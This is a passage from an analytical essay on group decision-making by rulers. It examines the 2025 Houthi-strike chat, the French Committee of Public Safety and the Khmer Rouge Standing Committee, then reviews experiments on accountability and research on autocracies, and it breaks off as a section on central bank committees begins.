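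Others gave Vance some support. Joe Kent, a senior intelligence official, saw nothing urgent about the timing. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said a delay would not hurt his agency and would give it time to find better leads on the Houthi leadership. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged Vance to take his concerns to the president, but favored going ahead, partly because news of the plan might leak and make them look indecisive. Within an hour, Vance told Hegseth that they should go ahead if Hegseth thought they should.

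The eight questions give a mixed prediction for this group. It was large, and its members disagreed about how much to do for Europe, which should have made agreement harder. But they all served one president, who had far more power than any of them. They agreed quickly, and the strikes began the next day. Polythink is therefore a poor description, despite the initial disagreement and the leak, which was an accident, not a move by one faction against another.

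Groupthink fits somewhat better, because Vance offered to keep his concerns to himself for the sake of consensus. The published messages also contain little about whether bombing would stop the attacks on shipping, though officials may have discussed this elsewhere. But Vance stated his doubts plainly, and Hegseth did not tell him to keep quiet. Vance's reply also doesn't show that anyone had changed his mind about Europe or oil prices. He may have gone along without being persuaded, as McCauley thought some of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers had. Newgroup syndrome is also possible, because the administration was less than eight weeks old.

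The messages can't show whether the group made Trump bolder, because he wasn't in the chat and had already met with some of its members. Later that morning an account labeled "S M", apparently Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, wrote that the president had clearly given a green light. Hegseth agreed, and after that nobody in the published messages argued for a delay.

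## Two revolutionary executives: the Committee of Public Safety and the Khmer Rouge leadership

Unlike Vance, members of some revolutionary governments could not count on being able to disagree with their colleagues without risking their lives. The Committee of Public Safety governed France during the Terror of 1793 and 1794, when revolutionary courts sent thousands of people to the guillotine. The Standing Committee of the Communist Party of Kampuchea, known as the Khmer Rouge, governed Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, when well over a million people died. Both groups eventually killed some of their own members.

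Both groups are famous because they were so violent, so they can't show that sharing power generally makes rulers extreme. They are more useful for studying how a small group becomes extreme, and whether the group as a whole or its dominant member was responsible.

### Twelve men in Paris

In the spring of 1793 France was at war with most of its neighbors and faced a royalist revolt in the Vendée, in the west. On April 6 the National Convention, the elected assembly, created the Committee of Public Safety to direct the war and supervise the ministers. The Convention chose the members from its own deputies, and their powers lapsed each month unless it renewed them.

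The Center for History and New Media's *Committee of Public Safety* describes a stable membership of twelve from July 1793 to July 1794, though the twelve came together over several weeks. The Convention elected nine men on July 10, and Maximilien Robespierre replaced one of them later that month. Two military specialists joined in August. Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, two of the harshest members, joined on September 6, the day after a crowd entered the Convention to demand bread and the punishment of traitors. Jacques Thuriot, who thought his colleagues too severe, resigned two weeks later. The Jacobin Club, the radical society that dominated revolutionary politics, later expelled him, but he survived. That left these twelve:

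| Members | Main work |
|---|---|
| Robespierre, Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, Georges Couthon | General policy and, from April 1794, a police bureau |
| Billaud-Varenne, Collot d'Herbois | Correspondence with deputies on missions to the provinces |
| Bertrand Barère | Reports to the Convention |
| Lazare Carnot, Prieur of the Côte-d'Or | Armies and weapons |
| Robert Lindet | Food and supplies |
| Jeanbon Saint-André | The navy |
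| Prieur of the Marne | Missions to the provinces and armies |
| Marie-Jean Hérault de Séchelles | Diplomacy, until his colleagues shut him out |

World History Encyclopedia's *Committee of Public Safety* rates the committee's administration among the most efficient of the revolutionary decade, because each man did the work that suited him. The committee had no chairman. Several members signed each order, but often only one or two had studied the matter, and the others signed on trust. Carnot claimed after the Terror that he had signed many police orders without reading them. Colleagues were then facing punishment for those orders, so he had good reason to exaggerate. If he was telling the truth, we can't learn much from the signatures about how many people made a decision, though each signer shared the blame.

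The monthly renewal was usually a formality, but not always. In September 1793 critics in the Convention attacked the committee over the conduct of the war, but the committee won a vote of confidence. In December the Convention agreed to choose new members, then changed its mind the next day.

### What the twelve wanted at the start

Few of them had been eager to kill at the start. In May 1791 Robespierre asked an earlier assembly to abolish the death penalty. In *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015), the historian Timothy Tackett used letters and diaries from these years to trace how their writers changed. He argues that most revolutionary leaders did not want violence in 1789. On his account, they came to see conspirators everywhere because of real plots, widespread rumors, and the king's attempt to flee in 1791.

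By the time they joined the committee, though, they were more radical than the average deputy in the Convention that elected them. Almost all had supported executing the king in January 1793, when the Convention as a whole split 387 to 334.

Palmer's *Twelve Who Ruled* treats each member of the Committee of Public Safety as an individual, which makes their differences easier to see. Carnot and Lindet were mainly administrators. Robespierre thought that a republic could survive only if its citizens were virtuous. Collot went to Lyon in November 1793 to punish the city for a revolt, and his commission had hundreds of prisoners shot, some with cannon.

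### From clemency to the guillotine

That winter, two groups outside the committee pulled it in opposite directions. The followers of the journalist Jacques Hébert wanted more executions and harsher treatment of merchants who hoarded food. Georges Danton, who had sat on the committee until July, and his friend Camille Desmoulins wanted the Terror to ease. In December Desmoulins publicly called for a committee of clemency.

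Robespierre was at first fairly close to the second group. On December 20 he persuaded the Convention to set up a body to look for people wrongly imprisoned. Six days later Billaud got the plan cancelled. Collot, who had just come back from Lyon, too had a personal reason to oppose clemency, because he might have to answer for the killings if the government decided they had gone too far.

The committee then destroyed both groups. Hébert and his allies died on the guillotine on March 24, 1794, and Danton and Desmoulins followed on April 5. Hérault, whom his colleagues suspected of passing secrets to foreigners, died with Danton, and nobody replaced him on the committee.

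Billaud seems to have demanded Danton's death before Robespierre did. In July he told the Convention that Robespierre had flown into a rage when Billaud first raised the idea. He meant this as an accusation, since protecting Danton still counted as a crime. But Robespierre gave way and supplied Saint-Just with notes for the speech against Danton, his old ally. Lindet refused to sign the order for the arrests when the committee met with the Committee of General Security, which ran the police. He reportedly said he was there to feed citizens and not to kill patriots. He kept his post, perhaps because the armies needed him.

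### The Law of 22 Prairial

On June 10, 1794, or 22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar, Couthon presented a law that denied defense lawyers to people accused of political crimes. The court could convict them without hearing witnesses, and the only sentence was death. Many deputies feared that the law also let the committee send them to trial without the Convention's consent. They added a clause to prevent this, but Robespierre and Couthon made them withdraw it.

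It is uncertain how many of the committee's members knew about the law beforehand. The survivors later said that Robespierre and Couthon had prepared it alone, and that Billaud protested at the next meeting. The Committee of General Security had apparently not seen it. But the survivors were defending themselves, and Billaud and Barère had supported the law in public. The committee had also approved similarly loose rules a month earlier for a court at Orange, in the south, so the timing of the law probably surprised some members more than its contents did.

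In *The Incidence of the Terror* (1935), the historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences across France, 2,639 of them in Paris. Adding people who died in prison or without trial, he put the total at 35,000 to 40,000. His total excludes most of those killed in the Vendée civil war. By an often repeated count, the Paris court sentenced 1,251 people to death in the fourteen months before the new law and 1,376 in the seven weeks after it, a rise from about three a day to about 29. Some of this increase came from an earlier decision to close most provincial courts and send their prisoners to Paris.

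### The split of July 1794

By then the members were quarreling. Carnot and Saint-Just argued over the conduct of the war, and the Committee of General Security resented the new police bureau. Robespierre wanted to punish several deputies for their cruelty or corruption in the provinces, but his colleagues would not agree. He largely stopped attending meetings around the end of June.

On July 26 Robespierre told the Convention that traitors were sitting in it and in both committees, and he refused to name them. Every deputy who had ever quarreled with him therefore had reason to think himself a target, whereas a short list would have frightened only a few. That night the Jacobins drove out Billaud and Collot. The next day, 9 Thermidor, the Convention ordered the arrest of Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon, and they died on the guillotine on July 28.

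The Convention then changed the monthly renewal so that a quarter of the committee had to leave each month. On August 1 it repealed the Law of 22 Prairial.

### The Standing Committee in Phnom Penh

The leaders of Cambodia's Communist Party governed in secret. They did not announce that the party existed until September 1977, and orders came from *Angkar*, "the Organization". The best account of how they governed comes from the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the UN-backed court that tried the surviving leaders. Under the party's rules, a Central Committee held power between congresses, but the ECCC found that its Standing Committee, which met about once a week, held the real power.

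Khieu Samphan, the head of state, told investigators that the Khmer Rouge's Standing Committee had seven members, according to Chen's (2012) courtroom report, *A Short Speech by Nuon Chea and a Long Day of Document*. They were Pol Pot, the party secretary; Nuon Chea, his deputy; Ieng Sary, who ran foreign affairs; Son Sen, who ran the army staff and security; Vorn Vet, who ran industry; and two regional leaders, Sao Phim and Ta Mok. Khieu Samphan was not a member, but *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* notes that he often attended its meetings, and the appeal judges upheld that finding.

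If the committee met weekly, it would have held nearly 200 meetings by the time the regime fell. Only a small fraction of the minutes survive, mostly from late 1975 and the first half of 1976. The catalogue of the Documentation Center of Cambodia, an archive in Phnom Penh, lists some of them. Chen's list of those present on February 22, 1976, includes neither Sao Phim nor Ta Mok, and neither attended on March 11. The working group in the capital therefore consisted of only some members of the formal committee, plus a few useful outsiders.

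The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Standing Committee Minutes, March 11, 1976* (1976) show the group discussing Norodom Sihanouk, the former king, who had lent the revolution his name and now wanted to resign as its figurehead. The committee weighed his request fairly carefully, considering what Vietnam would say, how his departure would look to China, and how long foreign criticism would last. It decided to ask him to stay, and to accept his resignation if he insisted, but to keep him in the country either way.

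Two days later Khieu Samphan reported that Sihanouk would not change his mind. Pol Pot said the question was important enough for the Central Committee, but he had already prepared some ideas, and the Standing Committee "supported" them. The committee would not let Sihanouk leave or meet foreign diplomats, and it would call his sons home by telegram on the pretext of the New Year celebrations. It would not kill him unless he continued to resist.

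The minutes name the person who gave each report, then set out "Angkar's opinion" without recording who argued for what. Readers cannot tell whether anyone wanted to let Sihanouk go or to kill him at once, or whether Pol Pot had talked to Nuon Chea beforehand. The committee may have debated the matter for hours, but the minutes of March 13 attribute proposals only to Pol Pot.

### Emptying the cities

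The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh on April 17, 1975, and immediately drove its roughly two million people into the countryside. Nuon Chea testified that the party's Central Committee had decided on the evacuation in a series of meetings starting in 1973, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *City's evacuation defended*. He said it was necessary to get people food and prevent further loss of life. The party had already emptied smaller towns it captured during the war.

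Hou Youn, one of the movement's best-known intellectuals, reportedly objected to the speed of these changes. He disappeared in 1975, and historians still disagree about how he died.

The party's stated policy had been milder. *Communist Party of Kampuchea Policies on Class and on Dealing with Enemies* (Heder, 2012) examined what the party had told its own officials. In a 1977 speech, Pol Pot recalled that in 1960 the party had counted less than 5 percent of the population as enemies. It divided even those into people it could win over, people it could neutralize, and a remainder it had to isolate and attack. In a document from late 1974, the party told officials not to think "exclusively in terms of attacking" landlords, and to give them land to farm like everyone else. The party also warned officials never to threaten ordinary people.

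These were declared policies, and the leaders may have wanted more than they put in writing. In 1973 and 1974 they were already "smashing" people who resisted the new farming cooperatives. But the change after victory was large, whatever its cause.

### Who could order a killing

On March 30, 1976, the Central Committee issued a decision on who had the authority to "smash" people inside and outside the party. Zone committees decided for the zones, the large regions into which the party had divided the country. The Standing Committee decided for a few districts that belonged to no zone, the General Staff for the central army, and a central body for the party's own offices. The ECCC's *David CHANDLER*, a summary of the historian's testimony, quotes him calling the document "the closest we've got to ... a smoking gun".

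The decision spread responsibility widely. A member of the Standing Committee could approve the policy without choosing any victims, and a zone official could choose them and say the policy came from above.

According to Chandler, the victims of the purges were mainly people connected with the old regime until September 1976, and increasingly Communists after that. The best-known prison, S-21 in Phnom Penh, held mostly party members and soldiers. In the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002 02* (2018), the judges found that S-21 staff had killed at least 11,742 prisoners. The prisoner list has 4,371 entries for party officials and 156 for the prison's own staff, according to the ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre*.

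The purges eventually reached the top. By the summer of 1978, the party had arrested four of the men who had led the six original zones. A fifth, Sao Phim, killed himself that June as troops closed in on him, which left only Ta Mok. In November the party arrested Vorn Vet, who had attended the meeting on March 11, 1976, where the leaders decided how to handle Sihanouk.

Estimates of the death toll vary because Cambodia took no census between 1962 and the regime's fall. The historian Michael Vickery estimated about 740,000 excess deaths. The ECCC's judges cite 1.5 to 2 million, and the demographers Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, who reviewed the evidence for the court, preferred about 1.7 to 2.2 million. The country had about 8 million people in 1975. Hunger, overwork and disease caused a large share of the deaths, and execution most of the rest.

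### Did the center control the killing?

Historians disagree about how much of this the Standing Committee directed. In *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), Vickery argued that conditions differed so much between regions that no single plan could explain them. He saw a peasant revolution whose leaders were partly carried along by poor villagers' anger toward the cities. In *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), Ben Kiernan argued that Pol Pot's circle steadily extended its control over the zones through the purges.

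The court's findings are closer to Kiernan's view. Reports went up from village to district to zone, orders came down the same way, and officials in one zone had almost no contact with those in another. Only the Standing Committee had information from the whole country. Nuon Chea's lawyers replied that powerful zone leaders had run their own policies and plotted against the center.

The evidence is compatible with both views. Chandler testified that individuals had some leeway in how they carried out the revolution, and the March 1976 decision formally gave zone committees the power of life and death. Local leaders could therefore make a district much better or worse than its neighbor while following central policy. Vickery's picture fits 1975 better than 1978, by which time the center had replaced most of the zone leaders. So the Standing Committee's own decisions account for only part of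 the killing, though that part grew over time.

### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for the extremity of both groups. They often predict the same thing, so the useful evidence is where they differ.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded members polarize | Members become harsher together, in private as well as in public | Members are harsh in public and doubtful in private |
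| Members fear that others will denounce them as moderates | Private doubts, and a quick change of policy once the danger is gone | Members defend the policy when they have nothing to fear |
| War and scarcity | Killing rises and falls with military danger and hunger | Killing rises after victories |
| Zealots were selected before they took power | Members wanted much the same policies earlier | Members used to want milder ones |

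**Polarization** fits Cambodia better than France. The Standing Committee's core had worked together since the early 1960s, often in hiding, with few outsiders to contradict them. Thayer, in *Lunching with mass murderers*, found from interviews with the leaders that they came from quite different backgrounds, but by 1975 they had spent years agreeing with one another. The hardening of policy after 1974 is what one would expect from the experiments on like-minded groups. Without a record of each member's prior opinion, though, nobody can rule out that the members had always wanted the harsher policy and were waiting until they could carry it out.

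The French committee was less like-minded. Robespierre and Billaud disagreed about clemency in December 1793. They later came closer to agreement, mostly because one of them changed his position a great deal, and new arguments don't seem to have been the main reason he did.

Fear of denunciation explains that movement better. Suppose ten men must decide whether to arrest a colleague, and all ten privately think he is innocent. A man who objects alone has a 30 percent chance of being arrested next. If most of them objected, nobody would be in danger, but none of them can safely ask the others what they think. So all ten sign an arrest order that none of them wanted.

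Fear can also make members compete to be harsh. If the least zealous member is the most likely to be denounced, each member has to act more harshly than someone else, and the expected level of harshness rises even if nobody's convictions change. This resembles the social-comparison theory of polarization, except that members compete for safety rather than admiration.

In *Choosing Terror* (2013), the historian Marisa Linton argues that the Jacobin leaders lived under a terror of their own. A politician had to prove that his virtue was sincere, which nobody can really do, and an old friendship with the wrong man could become evidence of a plot. Robespierre had been a school friend of Desmoulins, but defending him in March 1794 would have been dangerous. Linton's account helps explain why Robespierre stopped defending him.

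The events after Thermidor also favor this explanation. Within days the Convention had repealed a law it had passed seven weeks earlier, and it soon began to empty the prisons. People who had become convinced that the Terror was necessary would presumably have taken longer to give it up. Fear can't be the full explanation, because Lindet refused to sign and nothing happened to him, and the others must have noticed.

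There is plenty of evidence that Cambodians below the leadership were afraid. Chandler thought that a written objection from Duch, the head of S-21, "would be suicidal". In The Cambodia Daily's *Villagers Reflect on Grim Angkar Executions*, a villager, Tun Roeuth, recalls a meeting where people voted on whether to kill a man. Nobody wanted to raise a hand, he said, but anyone who didn't would be accused of supporting the victim. Interrogators at S-21 also tortured prisoners until they named accomplices, which made denunciation nearly automatic. If each prisoner names five people and the police arrest a quarter of them, every arrest leads to 1.25 more, and the purge grows without any further decision from the committee.

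The evidence is weaker for the men at the top. Nuon Chea still defended the evacuation of Phnom Penh in court more than thirty years later, when nobody could have punished him for being a moderate. As a defendant, he had reason to justify himself, but he could have said he had been afraid to object. Sao Phim and Vorn Vet may have had doubts by 1978, and Chandler thinks at least some of the people purged did oppose the regime. But the court found that both men shared the leadership's purpose until the party turned on them.

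War and scarcity account for much of the French Terror. Greer found that most death sentences came from areas of civil war, and only 16 percent from Paris. The worst months were December 1793 and January 1794, when courts and commissions were dealing with prisoners after the defeat of the main rebel army in the Vendée. But executions in Paris kept rising for a month after the French won a major battle at Fleurus, in what is now Belgium, in June 1794. If the danger to the republic was driving these executions, they should have begun to fall after that victory.

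In Cambodia, war and hunger put real pressure on the Standing Committee, but it had created much of both. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities after a victory. Fighting with Vietnam began in May 1975, and the heaviest purges, in 1977 and 1978, coincided with its escalation, which Cambodia's own cross-border raids helped cause. The party's rice targets made the hunger worse. In June 1976 it was demanding three tons per hectare, perhaps three times what Cambodian farmers had usually grown. When the harvests fell short, it was easier to blame saboteurs than the target.

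Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out for Cambodia. Pol Pot, Nuon Chea and Ieng Sary had all held senior posts in the party since 1960, and anyone who disliked revolutionary violence had had fifteen years to leave. Selection explains the French case less well. The Convention picked men more radical than its average member, and it added Billaud and Collot under pressure from protesters, but it picked Carnot for his knowledge of armies. Robespierre had also wanted to abolish the death penalty when he was younger, which makes it difficult to describe him as a zealot for killing at that time.

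Selection can continue after a group takes power. Suppose five rulers rate how harsh they want to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Their average is 6. If they purge the mildest member, the average rises to 6.75, and if they then purge the next mildest, it rises to 7.33. The group has become harsher even though nobody has changed his mind. A historian who compared its decisions in the first and third years could easily mistake this for polarization.

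The purges would explain the Standing Committee's course only if the victims were milder than the survivors, and that isn't clear. Several of the victims had overseen brutal policies in their own zones. In France, the Committee of Public Safety killed Hébert's followers, who wanted more terror, before it killed Danton's, who wanted less. Both committees seem to have purged people for being rivals as much as for being moderates.

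### A real collective, or one man's instrument?

The French committee was a real collective for most of its existence. No member could dismiss another, and the Convention could remove any of them. Colleagues overruled Robespierre on the review of prisoners in December 1793, and in 1794 they refused to act against deputies he wanted to punish. He also restrained others. In October 1793 he stopped the Convention from putting on trial more than seventy deputies who had protested against an earlier purge, and for a while he protected Danton.

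The timing of the executions also shows that Robespierre was not solely responsible for them. They peaked in July 1794, when he was mostly absent from the committee. If he had been a dictator with eleven assistants, they should have slowed while he stayed at home. He was still partly responsible, because his supporters continued to work in the police bureau and the law of 22 Prairial was partly his.

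The group probably made Robespierre harsher toward Danton than he would have been alone, since Billaud wanted the arrest first and Robespierre resisted. On the Law of 22 Prairial, the influence, if any, seems to have gone the other way. His colleagues might have delayed or softened the law if he and Couthon had consulted them.

The Standing Committee was closer to a leader with advisers. In an earlier judgment, the ECCC found that Pol Pot and Nuon Chea together exercised the party's ultimate decision-making power, which left little for the other five members. No outside body could remove them. Chen reports that Khieu Samphan called the new People's Assembly "worthless" at a March 1976 meeting that Pol Pot attended. Heder notes in *Democratic Kampuchea polls 1976* that the party chose all the Assembly candidates from its own secret membership.

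Pol Pot's colleagues had some role in governing. The Standing Committee divided up the ministries among them in October 1975, and a meeting about the Vietnamese border in early March 1976 seems to have taken place without him. Nuon Chea may have influenced him a great deal in private. But a group restrains its leader only if members can refuse him and keep their positions. By late 1978 Pol Pot could have a member of the committee arrested, and the surviving minutes record no case of the committee rejecting one of his proposals.

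## Accountability experiments and rulers who answer to no one

By 1978 nobody in Cambodia could safely ask Pol Pot to explain a decision. Experiments on accountability, in which people expect to explain their views or choices to somebody else, only partly support the idea that a ruler in that position decides worse than one who has to justify himself.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people become more careful and self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they make up their minds, they must not know what their audience thinks, and the audience must care more about how they decided than about the outcome. Tetlock, who ran many of the experiments, told the magazine Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience, and that most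 forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

### Before and after making up one's mind

In 1983, Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read evidence about a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first, so the same facts in a different order led them to a different conclusion. Sluga explains in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, that having to justify the verdict reduced this bias only when people knew they would have to do so before they started reading.

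The audience's opinions matter too. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, a freeze on nuclear weapons and university tuition. Some expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half the people wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and half afterward.

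Coders then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who contrasted the horror of some crimes with the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal opinions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
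|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex way when they didn't know their audience's views and had not yet committed to an opinion. When they knew the audience's views, they mostly moved their own opinions toward them. Once people had recorded an opinion, those who had to defend it thought more simply than those who didn't, and looked for reasons why they were right.

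The improvement was small. Even the best group averaged about 2, below the 3 that a person earned for recognizing two sides of a question. Complex thinking also isn't necessarily accurate, since a person can give a subtle argument for a bad policy.

Professionals also conform. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies joined a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than rely on the most accurate information. In a review, Hall (2015) links accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

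A ruler's advisers usually know a good deal about what he thinks. McGeorge Bundy, for example, could guess which way Kennedy or Johnson was leaning. The experiments suggest that if advisers answer only to the ruler, accountability will mainly encourage them to agree with him.

### Judging the process or the result

Process accountability means expecting to justify how one made a decision, and outcome accountability means expecting to be judged only on the result. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two in an experiment on escalation of commitment to a failing course. Students chose which of two beers a brewery should promote, learned that their choice had done badly, and then divided additional money between the two beers. Those who expected the researchers to judge how they had decided put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on results.

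Self-interest alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a minister has spent $100 million on a dam, and finishing it will cost another $50 million. Engineers think it has a 20 percent chance of working, and it will be worth $150 million if it does. The expected benefit of finishing is $30 million, so he should stop. But if the public will judge him only by whether the dam works, stopping guarantees that he fails, while continuing gives him a 20 percent chance of success. If he has to explain his reasoning instead, he must defend spending $50 million for an expected benefit of $30 million.

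Frightened people may find it even harder to abandon a failing policy. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 business simulation in which people put the most money into such a policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. However, Sluga notes that a later attempt did not reproduce the finding that accountability can make people commit more to a failing course of action.

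Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list other advantages of judging people on their process, such as more realistic estimates of probability and a more thorough search for information. But they doubt that the experiments made a fair comparison. People who had to justify their process usually didn't know which procedures the evaluator preferred, while people judged on outcomes often knew exactly the standard they had to meet. So the benefits may have come partly from not knowing the audience's views. The experimenters may also have seemed more respectful when they asked people to explain their reasoning in an interview than when they paid a bonus for good results.

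In a real organization, people tend to know the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking much. Johnson's afternoon meeting to hear George Ball would have looked good to anyone checking his procedure, though he had probably already decided. Patil and colleagues also cite evidence that outcome accountability works better for some tasks that depend on an overall impression rather than step-by-step analysis. It is hard to say whether a decision about war is such a task.

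### Groups that expect to explain themselves

Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991), in *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, studied accountability in groups under conditions meant to encourage groupthink. They were interested in a form of groupthink in which members are so pessimistic about a problem that they avoid facing it. The participants, 140 Dutch students, expected to answer for the decision individually, as a group, or not at all.

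Both kinds of accountability reduced the signs of groupthink, and individual accountability reduced them more. The researchers had expected individual accountability to have the larger effect because members who answer individually can't "hide in the crowd". Accountable groups found it harder to agree, spread influence more evenly, and made less risky decisions. This fits the idea that groups take risks partly because their members share the blame.

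A second experiment only partly confirmed these results. Kroon, Van Kreveld and Rabbie (1992), in *Group Versus Individual Decision Making*, again found that accountability reduced groupthink, but individual accountability was no more effective than collective accountability. The effects were also stronger in groups of men. It is therefore unclear whether a cabinet would decide better if each minister had to defend his own vote than if the ministers had to defend their decision together.

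Accountability may also help groups with hidden profiles. Sluga cites an experiment by Scholten and colleagues in which it improved information sharing and the quality of group decisions. But Sluga points out that researchers trying to correct biases generally used the favorable form of accountability, with early notice and an audience whose views people didn't know. Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how the forms that officials usually face affect decisions.

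Simply belonging to a committee doesn't seem to make people steadier. In *Groups, Group Members and Individuals* (Hart, Marciano and Winter, 2017), students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem chose between two boxes 100 times. One box had a 60 percent chance of containing a coin and the other 40 percent, but the students had to learn this from experience. Some chose alone, and others voted in groups of three without talking.

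Groups chose the better box 73 percent of the time and individuals 72 percent. Both earned about 55 coins on average, compared with an expected 60 from always choosing the better box. But groups were more likely than individuals to switch after finding their box empty. Members whose votes had decided the outcome reacted especially strongly. This counts against Blinder's idea that committees insure against erratic decisions, although these groups couldn't discuss anything.

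Hart and colleagues call members accountable if their votes were on the winning side. Nobody had to justify a vote, so the experiment tests responsibility more than accountability in Tetlock's sense. In a second experiment, leaders who chose for three people did not react significantly more strongly to bad results than people who chose only for themselves. Responsibility for others therefore can't fully explain why the groups were so changeable.

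### When a leader feels powerful

A leader's sense of power can also affect what the group hears. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick made some team leaders feel powerful by having them recall a time when they had power over other people. These leaders talked more, their teammates communicated less openly, and their teams did worse on tasks that required pooling information.

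The effect appeared only when the leader held a formal position, which suggests that the other members were deferring to the position and not just to a talkative colleague. It disappeared when the experimenters reminded leaders that everyone on the team had something to contribute. If a short writing exercise can have this effect on students, years of unchallenged rule might well have a larger one. But the experiment changed how powerful leaders felt without giving them any power to punish people, and that power probably did more to keep people around Johnson or Pol Pot silent.

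### Autocrats and the people who can remove them

Some dictators can lose their jobs even without independent courts, a free press or real elections. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) asked whether that risk affects how often they start international conflicts. She sorted autocracies by whether other members of the regime could punish the leader and whether civilians or soldiers dominated the regime.

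| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can reliably punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly civilian | Machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq |
| Mostly military | Junta, such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Weeks classified each regime using country specialists' answers to questions such as whether people needed the leader's personal favor to reach high office and whether he controlled the security services. She then compared how often countries started military disputes, which ranged from threats and shows of force to full wars.

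Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while juntas, bosses and strongmen started conflicts more often. Weeks explains this by what each leader's audience wants. Civilian officials tend to be skeptical of war, so a leader who needs their support has a reason to avoid it. Military officers are readier to use force, so a junta's members may be able to punish their leader without making him more peaceful. Bosses and strongmen have no audience able to restrain them, and Weeks adds that they tend to be personally inclined to use force.

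Insiders did punish some leaders. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, complaining about risky ventures such as putting missiles in Cuba and about his habit of deciding without them. Argentina's generals forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after his defeat in Kuwait.

Hermann and Hermann found that single groups were more hostile than predominant leaders, but their measure of hostility included words as well as actions, and the groups were no readier to use force. Their results therefore need not contradict Weeks's. A party committee could plausibly denounce its enemies more often than a lone dictator would, yet attack them less.

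### Does the lack of restraint cause the conflicts?

One objection is that the specialists may have let a leader's foreign policy influence how they classified his regime. Someone who knows that Saddam Hussein invaded two neighbors may be readier to say that nobody could restrain him. Questions about appointments reduce this risk, because a specialist can answer them without considering foreign policy. But they are hard to answer for secretive governments, and a leader's power can change greatly while he is in office.

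Conflict could also produce personal rule, as when a leader uses a war to jail his rivals and take over the security services. Or a dangerous neighborhood might both bring soldiers to power and cause more disputes. Checking whether the personal rule or the conflict came first helps, but not if a leader removed his colleagues because he was already planning a war they would oppose.

Weeks's point about the kind of people who become bosses and strongmen complicates comparisons between regimes. A man who has fought his way to sole power may be unusually willing to use force, and he might have been just as aggressive if he had colleagues who could remove him. This makes it hard to separate the effect of his character from the effect of having nobody to stop him.

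Other researchers agree that autocracies differ but disagree about why. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, report that earlier work had found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personal dictatorships more prone to conflict. That work relied on data from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose questions Weeks also drew on, so the two results aren't fully independent. In 2006 Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued that whether the military or a party ruled mattered much more than whether one person or several held power. If they are right, sharing power among officers would do little to prevent wars.

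### Colleagues and outsiders

The people who can remove a party leader are his colleagues. They often helped make the decision they are judging, and he has usually known their opinions for years. But in most accountability experiments, people expected to explain themselves to a stranger who had taken no part in the decision. A party committee therefore meets few of the conditions under which accountability improves thinking.

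If machines do start fewer wars because of their structure, it is probably because their leaders avoid wars for which their colleagues would punish them, not because they reason better than other dictators. The students who expected a liberal or conservative audience adjusted their opinions in much the same way, and in the experiments by Pinter and colleagues, leaders who had to answer to their own group competed more with its rival.

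Colleagues restrain a leader only when they oppose what the leader wants to do. In December 1979 a few senior members of the Soviet Politburo decided to invade Afghanistan, and the rest approved. The Soviet Union was a machine in Weeks's terms, but accountability to colleagues did little to prevent the invasion once the leading members agreed on it.

An outside body might catch a mistake that all the members share. The French Convention could do this for a time, because it could refuse to renew the Committee of Public Safety. But there is little direct evidence about ruling groups whose members can restrain one another while nobody outside can judge them. Laboratory participants always know that an experimenter is watching. Weeks compares leaders by whether their colleagues can punish them, but does not compare ruling groups by whether outsiders can punish all their members.

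Central bankers have an outside audience because transcripts of their meetings are published, though only years later. A junta or party committee that wanted its decisions reviewed would have to appoint the reviewer itself. It would probably choose someone whose opinions it already knew, and who knew that previous critics had been punished.

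## Monetary policy committees and single central bank governors

Central banks provide some of the best evidence about small ruling groups. Their committees decide several times a year whether to raise, cut or keep the interest rate. Many publish their votes, and anyone can later compare inflation with the target. A few countries have also moved the decision from one governor to a committee, so researchers can compare individual and group decisions in the same country, which historians can't do for the Khmer Rouge or the Kennedy White House.

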